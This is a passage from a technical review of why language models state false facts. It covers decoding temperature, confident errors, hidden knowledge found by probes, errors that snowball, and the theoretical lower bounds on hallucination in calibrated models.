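The true claim, then, led on roughly 22% of the questions, appeared but trailed on another 22%, and never appeared on the remaining 56%. A random draw was wrong 86.7% of the time and the greedy answer 78.8% of the time, so switching from sampling to greedy decoding removed about one error in eleven, net of any new errors it caused. The gain varied a lot between models. Greedy decoding doubled Gemma 2's accuracy, from 11.3% to 22.7%, but raised Llama 3's only from 16.4% to 22.1%.

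Gekhman and colleagues chose relations whose answers are hard to guess and discarded the roughly 8% of questions on which every sample was right. An easier test would have a larger share of questions where the true claim is the most probable. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) used two such tests, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, on three base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took six answers per question, one greedy and five at temperature 0.5. On TriviaQA, all six were right for about two-thirds of the questions and all six were wrong for about 30%. On Natural Questions, the proportions were roughly reversed. On each test, fewer than 6% of the questions had both right and wrong answers.

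The mixed group is very small. If Olympia has probability 0.7, six answers sampled this way include at least one "Seattle" 57% of the time. If Seattle has probability 0.6 instead, they include at least one "Olympia" 66% of the time. Questions with probabilities like these would mostly end up in the mixed group, so they can't make up much more than a tenth of either test. On most questions, these models either nearly always produce the true claim or hardly ever do, and the temperature setting doesn't matter much in either case.

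Six wrong answers could still be six different guesses, whose disagreement gives a warning, or one false claim repeated six times.

### Errors that come back

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied repeated false claims directly in *The Alignment Paradox*. They collected greedy answers to 22,267 trivia questions from five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, before and after post-training. They classed a false answer as a confident error if its tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. For 1,000 confident errors from two of the post-trained models, they sampled ten new answers to each question.

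| Model and temperature | Error persisted | Right answer appeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, 0.7 | 68.4% | 7.1% |
| Mistral-7B, 1.0 | 44.1% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, 0.7 | 72.3% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, 1.0 | 49.5% | 10.8% |

These errors persist partly because Huang and colleagues selected them for their high probability. A four-token answer with a geometric mean token probability of 0.95 has a probability of 0.81, so about eight in ten draws at temperature 1 should repeat it word for word. The lower figures in the table make sense only if an error has to recur in all or nearly all ten draws to count as persistent. The column for right answers is more informative, because it shows that when resampling changed a confident error, the new answer was usually also false.

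Confident errors were also a minority, at 5% to 16% of the post-trained models' errors. Huang and colleagues report that post-training increased their number 10- to 35-fold. An increase fits the loss of calibration that other researchers have found, but the multiples are best treated as rough because the paper's tables are inconsistent. One table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy falling from 52% to 42% after post-training, while another implies a rise from about 36% to 48%. The tables also give different counts of confident errors for the base model.

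### The right answer just below the top

When a model's greedy answer is false, the right answer is often among the next most probable. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that names "Seattle" as the capital of Washington state while giving "Olympia" a high probability. On questions drawn from the database DBpedia, Llama 3 8B's most probable next token matched the right answer 17.2% of the time, and one of its top five tokens matched 57.9% of the time. They conclude that the models have stored far more knowledge than they express.

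The matching rule was very loose, though. A token counted as a match if it shared three consecutive characters with the right answer, so "San" would count as knowledge of San Diego even if the model was about to write "San Francisco". A high-ranked token can also have a tiny probability. If the top token has a probability of 0.95, the next one has at most 0.05.

Probabilities are a better guide than ranks. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer, in nine post-trained Qwen and Llama models of 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. Those tokens had a combined probability of at least 0.2 in between 16% and 47% of the wrong greedy answers, and the share rose with model size.

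In about 80% of the cases behind that larger figure, the greedy answer started with an acceptable token and then went wrong, as when the right answer was Adam Smith and the model wrote "Adam Levine". The probability of "Adam" covers both names, so it can't show how probable Adam Smith was. In the other 20%, the first token was wrong although the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2. Those cases made up only 3% to 10% of all the wrong answers.

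In some errors, a true claim's probability is split among several wordings. For one question, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The tokens "Saint", "St" and "C" had probabilities of 0.24, 0.12 and 0.13, and the beginning of "Moscow" had 0.31. Greedy decoding chose Moscow, even though the cathedral had about 0.50 in total. Sampling several answers and counting them by meaning would probably have produced the right one. According to Yeom and colleagues, this pattern is most common in small models and base models. In large post-trained models, the right answer's probability is typically concentrated on one wording and the wrong answer has a higher probability, so the error comes from the distribution.

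For obscure subjects, the right answer may not rank near the top of the model's distribution. Huang and colleagues measured the rank of the correct answer's first token when a model made a confident error. On TriviaQA the median rank was 5 or 6. On PopQA, which has many questions about little-known entities, it was 16 for one model and 42 for the other.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

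A model can reliably answer a question correctly after one prompt and get it wrong after another. Simhi and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and asked them again with a different introduction. Some introductions told the model to be accurate, some imitated an ordinary user, and one described two students who only need to pass a test. The greedy answer was now wrong for 4% to 6% of the questions from TriviaQA and 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

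The original prompts contained three worked examples and the new ones only one, so the introductions may not account for all of the loss. But even innocuous introductions produced errors, and different models mostly failed on different questions. When two models could both answer a set of questions, the ones they both got wrong after such an introduction were only 9% to 16% of those that either got wrong.

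Some of the errors were confident. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, named them CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". *HACK* puts them at 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions, depending on the model, the test and the measure of certainty. Some of these errors were not very certain, because the researchers set the threshold for certainty wherever it best separated wrong answers from right ones. For the base Mistral model, the threshold was a first-token probability of about 0.5. The post-trained Mistral's errors were more clearly certain, with about a fifth having a probability of 0.9 or more.

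These confident errors are not just noise, however. On Natural Questions, with confidence measured by first-token probability, the sets of confident errors that two different introductions produced overlapped by 26% to 41%, compared with 5% to 14% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size.

These errors belong to the distribution that follows the new introduction, even though the model evidently can produce the right answer. With that introduction, the greedy answer was false, and in the confident cases the false claim had most of the probability. Changing the prompt might fix the error, but lowering the temperature would make it more frequent.

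### Hidden knowledge

Hidden knowledge is factual information that researchers can recover from a model's internal states but not from its output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues made this precise by ranking answers. For each question they formed every possible pair of a right answer and a wrong one, and computed

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

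A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some score based on its internal states gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every score based on its output probabilities.

The internal score came from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's hidden state whether an answer is right. It was compared with three scores based on output probabilities: the answer's probability, its length-normalised probability, and P(True), the probability the model assigns to "true" when prompted to judge the answer.

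One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and "Volvo Buses" didn't appear once in 1,000 answers. The list had two right answers and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer to rank. The answer's probability ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) five, and the probe all eight.

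The probe had the highest average $K$ in all 12 combinations of model and type of question. P(True) was always second, and the probe's relative advantage over it averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every false one although none of the 1,000 samples was right. That share was 7.2% when the true answer also had to have a probability below 0.01.

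A decoder can recover hardly any of this. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to select an answer from the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. It rose to 32.0% when they added the true answer to the list by hand. The probe could identify many correct answers that sampling almost never produced.

The probe may have contributed knowledge of its own instead of only recognising correct answers. It learned from labelled examples, so it could in principle have picked up facts that the model lacks. It could not plausibly have memorised the test answers, because it is linear and Gekhman and colleagues trained it on about 2,000 separate questions. It is more plausible that it learned a general rule. For example, if the hidden state indicates the nationality of a person and of a proposed spouse, a linear probe could learn that spouses often share one. The probe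 would then be combining the model's information into a guess that the model itself does not make.

The answers to those 9% of questions also differ in origin, because the model generated all the wrong ones and the right one came from outside. A probe could be responding to that difference. But its positive training examples were right answers that the model had produced by greedy decoding, and its negative ones were wrong answers sampled at high temperature. A shortcut learned from such examples should favour answers that the model readily produces, so it would push an answer that never appeared in 1,000 draws towards the bottom of the ranking.

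The experiment is good evidence that the model contains information that someone with labelled examples could extract, but weaker evidence that the model can use that information to write the answer.

Ranking answers is a harder test than detecting errors, because a probe can detect an error without any information about what the right answer is. In *The Alignment Paradox*, probes separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of up to about 0.8.

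*HACK* also includes a check called steering. Simhi and colleagues computed vectors for the average difference between a model's internal states for right and wrong answers, and added a multiple of them to those states while the model was answering. They used the same vectors for every question, so the vectors could not supply the answer to any particular one. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions that the model had previously answered reliably, and 5% to 7% of the errors on questions that it had never got right. This supports the idea that the two groups differ in what the model has stored. Still, steering left most of the errors on known questions uncorrected, although the model had already answered those questions correctly under a different prompt.

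### Stored facts that a question does not bring out

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts that a model has not encoded from facts that it has encoded but cannot recall. It measures both from what the model writes, without using probes.

The study used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test encoding, it gave a model the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact, then had the model complete the sentence in one task and answer a question about the fact in another. A fact counted as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers were right on at least one of the two tasks. To test recall, the study asked four questions without the passage, two in the original direction ("Where did Oasis play their first show?") and two in reverse ("Which band played its first show there?"). A fact counted as known only if more than half of the answers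 were right on all four questions. Each prompt was sampled eight times at temperature 1, so the threshold corresponds to a claim probability of about one half.

The strongest of 13 models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when answering without thinking, meaning without first writing out intermediate text.

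The definitions create part of this gap. A model with a 90% chance of passing each task independently would pass at least one of two encoding tasks 99% of the time, but all four recall questions only 66% of the time. These figures are close to the real ones, even though recall is no harder than completion for this model.

Calderon and colleagues would answer that the failures follow a pattern. Rewording a question made no significant difference, but the popularity of the fact and the direction of the question did. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited. Among encoded facts, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When the reverse questions were multiple-choice, models answered them about as well as the direct ones, or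 better, so the link between the two entities was evidently stored. Encoding and recall therefore probably do differ, although the size of the difference depends on the rule that a model must pass all four questions.

Larger models mainly improved by encoding more facts. The share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter version, and failures of recall made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

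In terms of claim probabilities, a model encodes a fact but fails to recall it when the true claim has most of the probability after the Wikipedia passage but not after at least one of the plain questions. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some of the information probes find is of this kind, and that the right context would bring it out. This failure is usually an error of the distribution, and a repair has to change the text that the model is continuing.

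Thinking can help a model recall a fact through the additional text the model writes itself. In models trained for it, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with at most 20% of the facts that were not encoded. With thinking on, the strongest models failed to recall only 11% to 12% of the facts, and about 10% to 20% were available to them only this way. Answers to a given question also became more consistently correct, which suggests that the gains did not come from adding variety until a right answer turned up by luck. The facts were simple and needed no chain of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps models retrieve what they have stored.

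### When one false claim leads to another

The questions so far had short answers. In a longer text, the model continues from any false claim it has already made, which can mix errors from the distribution with errors from sampling.

Suppose a model is asked whether 9,677 is prime and assigns a probability of 0.7 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No". The number is prime, so if the decoder draws "No", that is a sampling-induced error. The natural way to explain a "No" is to give a factorisation, and any factorisation of a prime into smaller numbers is false. Even greedy decoding from that point on would almost certainly produce another falsehood, so the false factorisation is an error of the distribution after "No".

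Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, demonstrated the effect with the ChatGPT and GPT-4 models of the time. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, and average accuracy was 40% for ChatGPT and 17% for GPT-4. The models then justified their wrong answers with false claims. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9,685. It answered "no" when asked in a separate conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9,677. ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false justifications as incorrect when they were presented separately, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

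Sampling did not cause these errors. Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the false "No" was already the most probable opening, and error rates were similarly high at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. They argue that a model does too little computation per token to determine whether a large number is prime, so an immediate answer has to be partly a guess. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to at most 10% on the primes and 30% on the flights. Models that reason before answering largely avoid this version of the problem, but long factual texts still contain many claims that later sentences build on.

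*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested such texts using Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in the largest. The rate of false claims after a true one fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest. Multiplying 29% by 1.71 shows that about half of the largest model's claims were false after a false one.

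The paper's title overstates this decline in accuracy. On one benchmark, the share of false claims made by the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 11% at the start of its responses to about 28% at the end. For the smallest model, it rose from 63% to about 72%. The larger model's error rate increased more in relative terms but remained far lower throughout.

False claims could also cluster for reasons other than snowballing. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) lists three possible causes of rising error rates in long responses: errors that propagate, difficulty working with a long context, and the model running out of facts it has stored reliably. If a biography moves from a person's career to obscure family details, the model may make several false claims in a row without one causing the next. Chakrabarti left out responses whose claims were all true or all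 false, which removes some differences in difficulty between topics but not differences within a response.

To test for causation, Chakrabarti intervened during generation. A stronger model scored the candidate tokens, and where the two models diverged enough, the procedure reduced the spread of their disagreement while holding its average fixed. Applied only between a false claim and the next claim, it prevented 21% to 60% of the second falsehoods, which shows that what happens between the claims matters. But the procedure lowers the probability of tokens on which the stronger model disagrees unusually strongly, so it may also import that model's knowledge. We therefore can't tell from this result how much of the improvement came from keeping the first error from leading to the second.

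Resampling can mislead when a text contains a run of false claims. In Chakrabarti's 8-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy averaged 0.255 for the first false claim in a run and 0.167 for those that followed, so the later ones looked more stable. Someone who tests only a late claim, with all the earlier text in place, may find a stable and confident error of the distribution. Finding where the errors began requires cutting the text back to just before the first false claim and resampling from there.

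## How much falsehood a well-trained distribution must contain

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that for some kinds of fact, a base model that predicts text well must give false claims a certain amount of probability, even if every sentence in its training data is true. Improving the training that produces a base model therefore can't eliminate these errors, though other kinds of training might.

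### Facts that no rule predicts

The theorem covers arbitrary facts, meaning those that can't be inferred from other facts. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. Birthdays are also arbitrary. The inequality 572 < 120,523 is different because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and apply it to numbers that weren't in its training data.

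The rest of the setting is as favourable to the model as possible. The world doesn't change, every training document contains at most one claim, all the claims are true, and no prompt steers the model toward false claims. The documents are independent draws from a single distribution. The model produces text by pure sampling, and its false-claim rate is the total probability it gives to false claims.

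How high that rate must be depends on how much the model hasn't seen. Suppose a training set contains ten statements about birthdays: five about Albert Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about two town councillors. The Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next such statement will be about somebody new. It is the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, here 2 out of 10, or 20%. (Half of the four people appear only once, but the estimate counts statements, not people.)

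The estimate works because the share of statements whose fact appears only once is, on average, nearly equal to the probability that the next statement contains an unseen fact. A fact with probability $q$ in each of $n$ independent statements adds an average of $q(1-q)^{n-1}$ to that share and $q(1-q)^n$ to that probability. These amounts differ by a factor of $1-q$, which is close to 1 for any rare fact.

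### The 2024 bound

With probability at least 99%, the false-claim rate satisfies

$$\text{false-claim rate} \;\ge\; \hat m - \text{Mis} - \frac{300\,|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $\hat m$ is the Good–Turing estimate, $n$ is the number of training documents, $|F|$ is the number of true claims of the relevant kind, and $|H|$ is the number of plausible false ones. For claims about lunches, false claims outnumber true ones by so much that the third term is almost zero. The last term accounts for the error in the estimate and is tiny for a large training set.

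Mis is the model's miscalibration. Kalai and Vempala measure it by comparing the model's probabilities for claims with how often fresh text makes those claims, whereas calibration usually concerns how often the claims are true. Mis is zero if, for every $z$, the claims to which the model gives probability $z$ have an average probability of $z$ in the text it is imitating. Different wordings of a claim count as the same claim.

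The proof starts from the share of fresh text that states facts absent from the training data, which is about $\hat m$. A calibrated model must therefore put roughly the same share of its probability on claims absent from that data. Kalai and Vempala assume that, given the training data, all of these unseen claims are equally likely to be true, so the model has no basis for favoring the true ones. Since false claims far outnumber true ones, nearly all of that probability goes to false claims.

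In general, the bound cannot be raised much. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple algorithm that memorises every fact in the training data and spreads a probability of $\hat m$ evenly over all other claims. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its false-claim rate is at most $\hat m$. It gets right even the facts it has seen only once, so the theorem does not imply that models get such facts wrong, although it is commonly misread that way. The algorithm's errors concern facts it has never seen, and the once-seen facts serve only to estimate how many of those there are.

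The theorem applies to some kinds of falsehood much more than others. If half of all posts about lunch state a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it describes. References to published articles usually appear many times, so the theorem gives no reason for a model to invent them, although early chatbots notoriously did. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause.

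### Writing valid text and recognising it

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from arbitrary facts to errors of every kind. It compares generating text with judging whether a given text is valid, which seems easier.

Call the set of valid texts $V$ and the set of plausible but erroneous ones $E$. The training distribution $p$ produces only valid texts. In the judging task, half of the examples come from $p$ and half are errors picked uniformly at random from $E$. Any language model $\hat p$ can do this task if we let it accept a text whenever the text's probability exceeds $1/|E|$. Then

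$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the probability that the model generates an error, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") is the share of examples it misjudges, and $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration. If $A$ is the set of texts above the threshold, $\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$, the difference between the model's total probability for those texts and their total probability in the training distribution.

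The factor of 2 comes from treating the two sides of the threshold separately. An error above the threshold appears in the judging task with probability $1/(2|E|)$, but the model generates it with probability greater than $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as high. Below the threshold, the misjudged texts are the valid ones. Twice their total probability in the task equals $p$'s total probability below the threshold, which differs from the model's total there by at most $\delta$. There are at most $|V|$ valid texts below the threshold, each with model probability at most $1/|E|$, so they contribute at most $|V|/|E|$ to the model's total, and the rest must fall on errors.

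If a model can't tell valid texts of some kind from errors at all, it misjudges half the examples. The rate of false output is roughly twice the rate of misjudgment, so nearly everything the model generates of that kind will be false.

The bound is useful only if $\delta$ is small, and ordinary training tends to make it small. Imagine adding a single dial to the finished model that multiplies the probability of every text in $A$ by $s$ and then rescales. The training loss, as a function of the dial, is

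$$L(s) = \text{constant} - p(A)\log s + \log\big(1 - \hat p(A) + s\,\hat p(A)\big)$$

and its slope at $s = 1$, where the dial changes nothing, is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$. The size of that slope is exactly $\delta$. If $\delta$ were not zero, turning the dial slightly would improve the model's predictions, and a flexible network trained to predict text should already have found that improvement. Post-training optimises for other things, and it often damages the ordinary kind of calibration, so the argument doesn't protect the bound for a chatbot.

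The 2025 theorem also covers errors that arise because a model is too weak for the task, rather than because it lacks facts. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", it must be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues found a similar failure in DeepSeek-V3, which always answered 2 or 3 when asked ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out and counts correctly. A better model can remove errors of this type, but it still can't reliably give the birthday of someone who isn't in its training data.

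Neither proof depends on the model producing one token at a time. Any distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-token predictions, and the training loss is the same either way. A model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" is committed to giving a date even if it hasn't learned the right one, but the same statistical cause of error would apply to a model that produced the whole sentence at once. Kalai and Vempala accept that generating token by token may cause additional errors when a model has too little computation per token, as in the questions about prime numbers that Zhang and colleagues used.

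### When a fifth of birthdays appear only once

Birthdays show what the bounds amount to in numbers. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The third term of the 2024 bound is then 300/364, or 0.82, which wipes out an $\hat m$ of 0.20, so at 99% confidence that theorem guarantees nothing about birthdays. Kalai and colleagues proved a version for questions with arbitrary answers that does much better. Again with 99% probability,

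$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and sr, the singleton rate, is the share of them that answer a question the training data answers only once.

If sr is 0.20 and $N$ is 100 million, the second term is 0.005 and the third is 0.015, so a base model with $\delta$ near zero must give a false birthday at least 18% of the time. The matching upper bound is 20.1%, so a calibrated model could keep its error rate to about that level. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 0.12 and the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%, although the best estimate is still about 20%.

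These figures are averages over questions asked as often as they appear in the training data. About 80% of those questions concern people whose birthdays the model has read, and it could answer all of them correctly. For anyone else, it is wrong 364 times out of 365. Users who ask mostly about obscure people will therefore get false dates far more than 20% of the time.

### What a change of decoding can do

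Both theorems hold for any distribution, including one that temperature or truncation has reshaped. But the bound then depends on the reshaped distribution's miscalibration, which can grow so large that the bound no longer implies any minimum amount of falsehood.

Greedy decoding does this to the birthdays. Before decoding, the model gives the right date a probability of 1 for the people it knows and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for the others, so $\delta$ is zero. Greedy decoding gives a single date a probability of 1 for each of the others too, which raises $\delta$ to about 0.199 and lowers the guaranteed error rate from nearly 20% to zero. The actual error rate doesn't change, because one arbitrary date is as likely to be right as another.

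No decoder can do better if it has to name a date. A trick that Kalai and colleagues use in their proof shows why. The training data contains no information about an unseen birthday, so we can imagine that the true date is chosen at random after training. We can equally well imagine that it is chosen after the decoder has answered, so the way the decoder picks its answer can't improve its chance of being right.

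Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked directly whether a model can avoid falsehood by giving up calibration. They keep the 2024 setting and look at $\hat p(U)$, the probability that the model makes a claim absent from its training data. If at most $K$ claims are true and there are $|U|$ unseen ones, then

$$\text{expected false-claim rate} \;\ge\; \hat p(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{|U|}\right)$$

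whether or not the model is calibrated, and however large the training set is. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen claims hits mostly false ones, and a model that concentrates on one claim has almost certainly concentrated on a false one. The only complete escape is never to say anything new.

Decoding can move a model in that direction if the model chooses its own subject. Suppose a model knows the birthdays of 1,000 people and mentions each in 0.08% of its statements about birthdays. It mentions each of another 1,000 people, whose birthdays it has never seen, in 0.02% of those statements. If every name is a single token, sampling at temperature 0.5 increases the 4-to-1 preference for known people to 16 to 1.

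| Decoding | False, if the model picks the person | False, if a user asks about an unknown person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure sampling | 20% | 99.7% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 6% | 99.7% |
| Greedy | 0% | 99.7% |

The middle column improves only because the model changes the subject, and under greedy decoding it mentions the same person every time. Changing the subject could be useful in a biography, where the writer may leave out whatever is uncertain, but it doesn't help someone who has asked a question.

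Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how rare facts and calibration relate to falsehood by varying the training rather than the decoding. They first used 10,000 facts about films to train models that predict each item from the one before it. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false statements stayed well below the share of once-seen facts, which the theory allows because miscalibration also rose.

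They then deliberately miscalibrated small transformer models by repeating some of the training examples. In T5-Small, which had learned invented biographies, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut the rate of false statements in free text by roughly 40%. Its answers to direct questions barely improved in accuracy, while those of an unaltered model kept slowly improving. One would expect this if the repetition made the model favour facts it had already learned well.

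The 40% figure probably shouldn't be carried over to chatbots, because T5 models have a separate component that reads the input. Late repetition increased falsehoods in the study's two GPT-2 models, which are closer to chatbots in design. Early repetition reduced falsehoods in those models, but only by 8% to 10%.

Das and Srivastava ran a smaller test with similar word-counting models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The more often a model produced a new sentence, the more often judges rejected its output. But the judges decided whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true, so the test has little bearing on factual claims.

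The weakest part of the theory is its assumption that all unseen claims are equally plausible, because real facts are often only partly arbitrary. A model that never saw a person's birthplace in training may still be able to guess the country from the name. Its most probable answer is then better than a random one, and a lower temperature can help. A lower temperature can't help in the extreme case where all 365 birthdays are equally plausible.

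### Models that abstain

Neither paper concludes that falsehood is inevitable, despite the title of the 2024 paper. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would never make a false claim, but it would predict text very poorly, because people who write about a birthday usually state the date. Kalai and Vempala similarly observe that a sentence already begun is unlikely to continue with something like "actually never mind, I have no idea", because hardly anybody writes that way.

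Abstention is the only way around the bounds that helps when a question asks for an unknown fact, such as a date, because it moves probability off the dates. Temperature and truncation are bad at this. Suppose a base model gives "I don't know" a probability of 1% and divides the rest equally among 365 dates. Abstaining is then the most probable single answer, since each date has only 0.27%. But if answers begin with the month, each month has a probability of about 8%, so greedy decoding will pick a month, because it chooses one token at a time and doesn't compare complete answers.

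Making "I don't know" likely at the right moments is therefore mostly a task for post-training, and its success depends partly on whether developers' tests reward guessing.

### Falsehoods copied from the training text

Both theorems assume that the training data is free of errors. Real training data contains many, and a good predictor reproduces them. If 60% of the training sentences that name the capital of Washington State give it as Seattle, a perfectly trained base model assigns Seattle a probability of 0.6. Errors reproduced this way are called imitative falsehoods, a term that Kalai and Vempala credit to Lin, Hilton and Evans, who released the TruthfulQA benchmark in 2021.

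This would explain the early finding that larger models did worse on this test of popular misconceptions, since a model that imitates human text better also imitates human mistakes better. But the benchmark is incomplete as a general test of factuality because it covers only popular misconceptions. A model could avoid every well-known myth and still invent a birthday for anyone it is asked about.

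As with other errors, a lower temperature suppresses a mistake found in only a minority of the relevant training sentences and amplifies one found in the majority. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. This is plausible because trainers can recognise a famous myth and penalise it, whereas they have no list of errors about arbitrary facts.

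### Probability on words that don't fit

A language model gives some probability to words that don't sensibly continue the text. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) explains this as a side effect of training. The loss for each word that actually came next is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which goes to infinity as that probability goes to zero. Giving almost no probability to a word that then appears produces a very large loss, so the model learns to give every word a little.

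They describe the model's next-word distribution as a mixture:

$$\hat P = \lambda\, P^{*} + (1-\lambda)\, Q$$

$P^{*}$ is the true distribution of text, $Q$ is close to uniform over the vocabulary, and $\lambda$ is close to 1. Truncation is then meant to undo the smoothing by removing the words that have probability only because of $Q$. If $\lambda$ is 0.8 and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, each such word has a probability of about 0.000004, but all of them together can have a probability of nearly 0.2.

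For that purpose, top-p removes the wrong words. GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so top-p at 0.95 removes every other surname, even one with a probability as high as 0.04, which is ten thousand times what smoothing could explain. Hewitt and colleagues propose η-sampling, which removes a word only if its probability is below a small fixed threshold and also low given how spread out the distribution is. Human readers found its long texts more plausible than those from top-p.

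Smoothing explains the made-up bird name "umidauda" in the whale story much better than it explains a false date. Common misconceptions are part of $P^{*}$, so truncation isn't designed to remove them. The same is true of wrong guesses at an unknown birthday. If each date is one token and all 365 are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.0027. This is above the fixed threshold of about 0.0009 that Hewitt and colleagues suggest, so η-sampling keeps them all. Top-p at 0.95 removes 18 dates at random.

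### Valid text and varied text

Truncation and low temperature make factual errors less likely by making output less varied. Theorists have separately studied whether a better method could avoid this loss of variety.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, frame the problem as a game without probabilities. A "language" is an infinite set of valid strings. An opponent picks a language from a list of candidates, which may be infinite, and reveals its strings one by one in any order. After each one, the generator must produce a new string, without feedback on whether it is valid. The generator succeeds if, after some finite time, it makes no more mistakes.

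Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can always succeed by restricting its output, even when it can never identify the language the opponent picked. Suppose one candidate language contains all strings, another contains only strings of even length, and every example so far has had even length. Producing only even-length strings is safe whichever candidate is right, but if the first is right, the generator misses every string of odd length. When the list of candidates is infinite, the generator may have to keep narrowing its output forever. They liken its early mistakes to hallucination and its later narrowness to mode collapse, in which a model produces only a few kinds of output.

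In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) studied generators that learn from random examples. They proved that, for most collections of candidate languages, no generator that works token by token can eventually be able to produce every unseen valid string without also producing invalid ones. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) independently reached similar conclusions in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*.

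Partial coverage is easier. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) showed that a generator can stay valid and still produce a positive fraction of the language. Kleinberg and Wei (2026) explain in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* that the best guaranteed fraction is one half. A string counts only if the generator produces it before the opponent reveals it, and an opponent who takes turns with the generator can reveal about half of the strings first. But good overall coverage can still leave large gaps. When Kleinberg and Wei required coverage in every sufficiently large region, so that a generator could not neglect whole topics or styles, they found that the best guaranteed fraction drops to zero for some collections of languages.

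These results don't give error rates for real models, which have no opponent and do use probabilities. They also matter less for factual questions than for open-ended writing. Someone who asks for the capital of Washington wants one valid answer, so it doesn't matter if the model never produces other valid answers.

Kalavasis and colleagues found that a generator can achieve both validity and full coverage for any list of candidates, but only if it sees labelled examples of invalid strings as well as valid ones. They suggest that feedback during post-training may supply the invalid examples. Temperature and truncation can't, because they only adjust the probabilities the model already has.

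## Measuring and limiting the errors that random sampling adds

Even when a model gives the true claim the highest probability, random sampling can produce a false one. To see how often this happens in ordinary prose, Lee and colleagues (2022) had models continue the same openings with and without randomness and checked both sets of texts against a reference. Researchers still test new decoders with the study's benchmark, FactualityPrompts.

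### Top-p against greedy decoding in 2022

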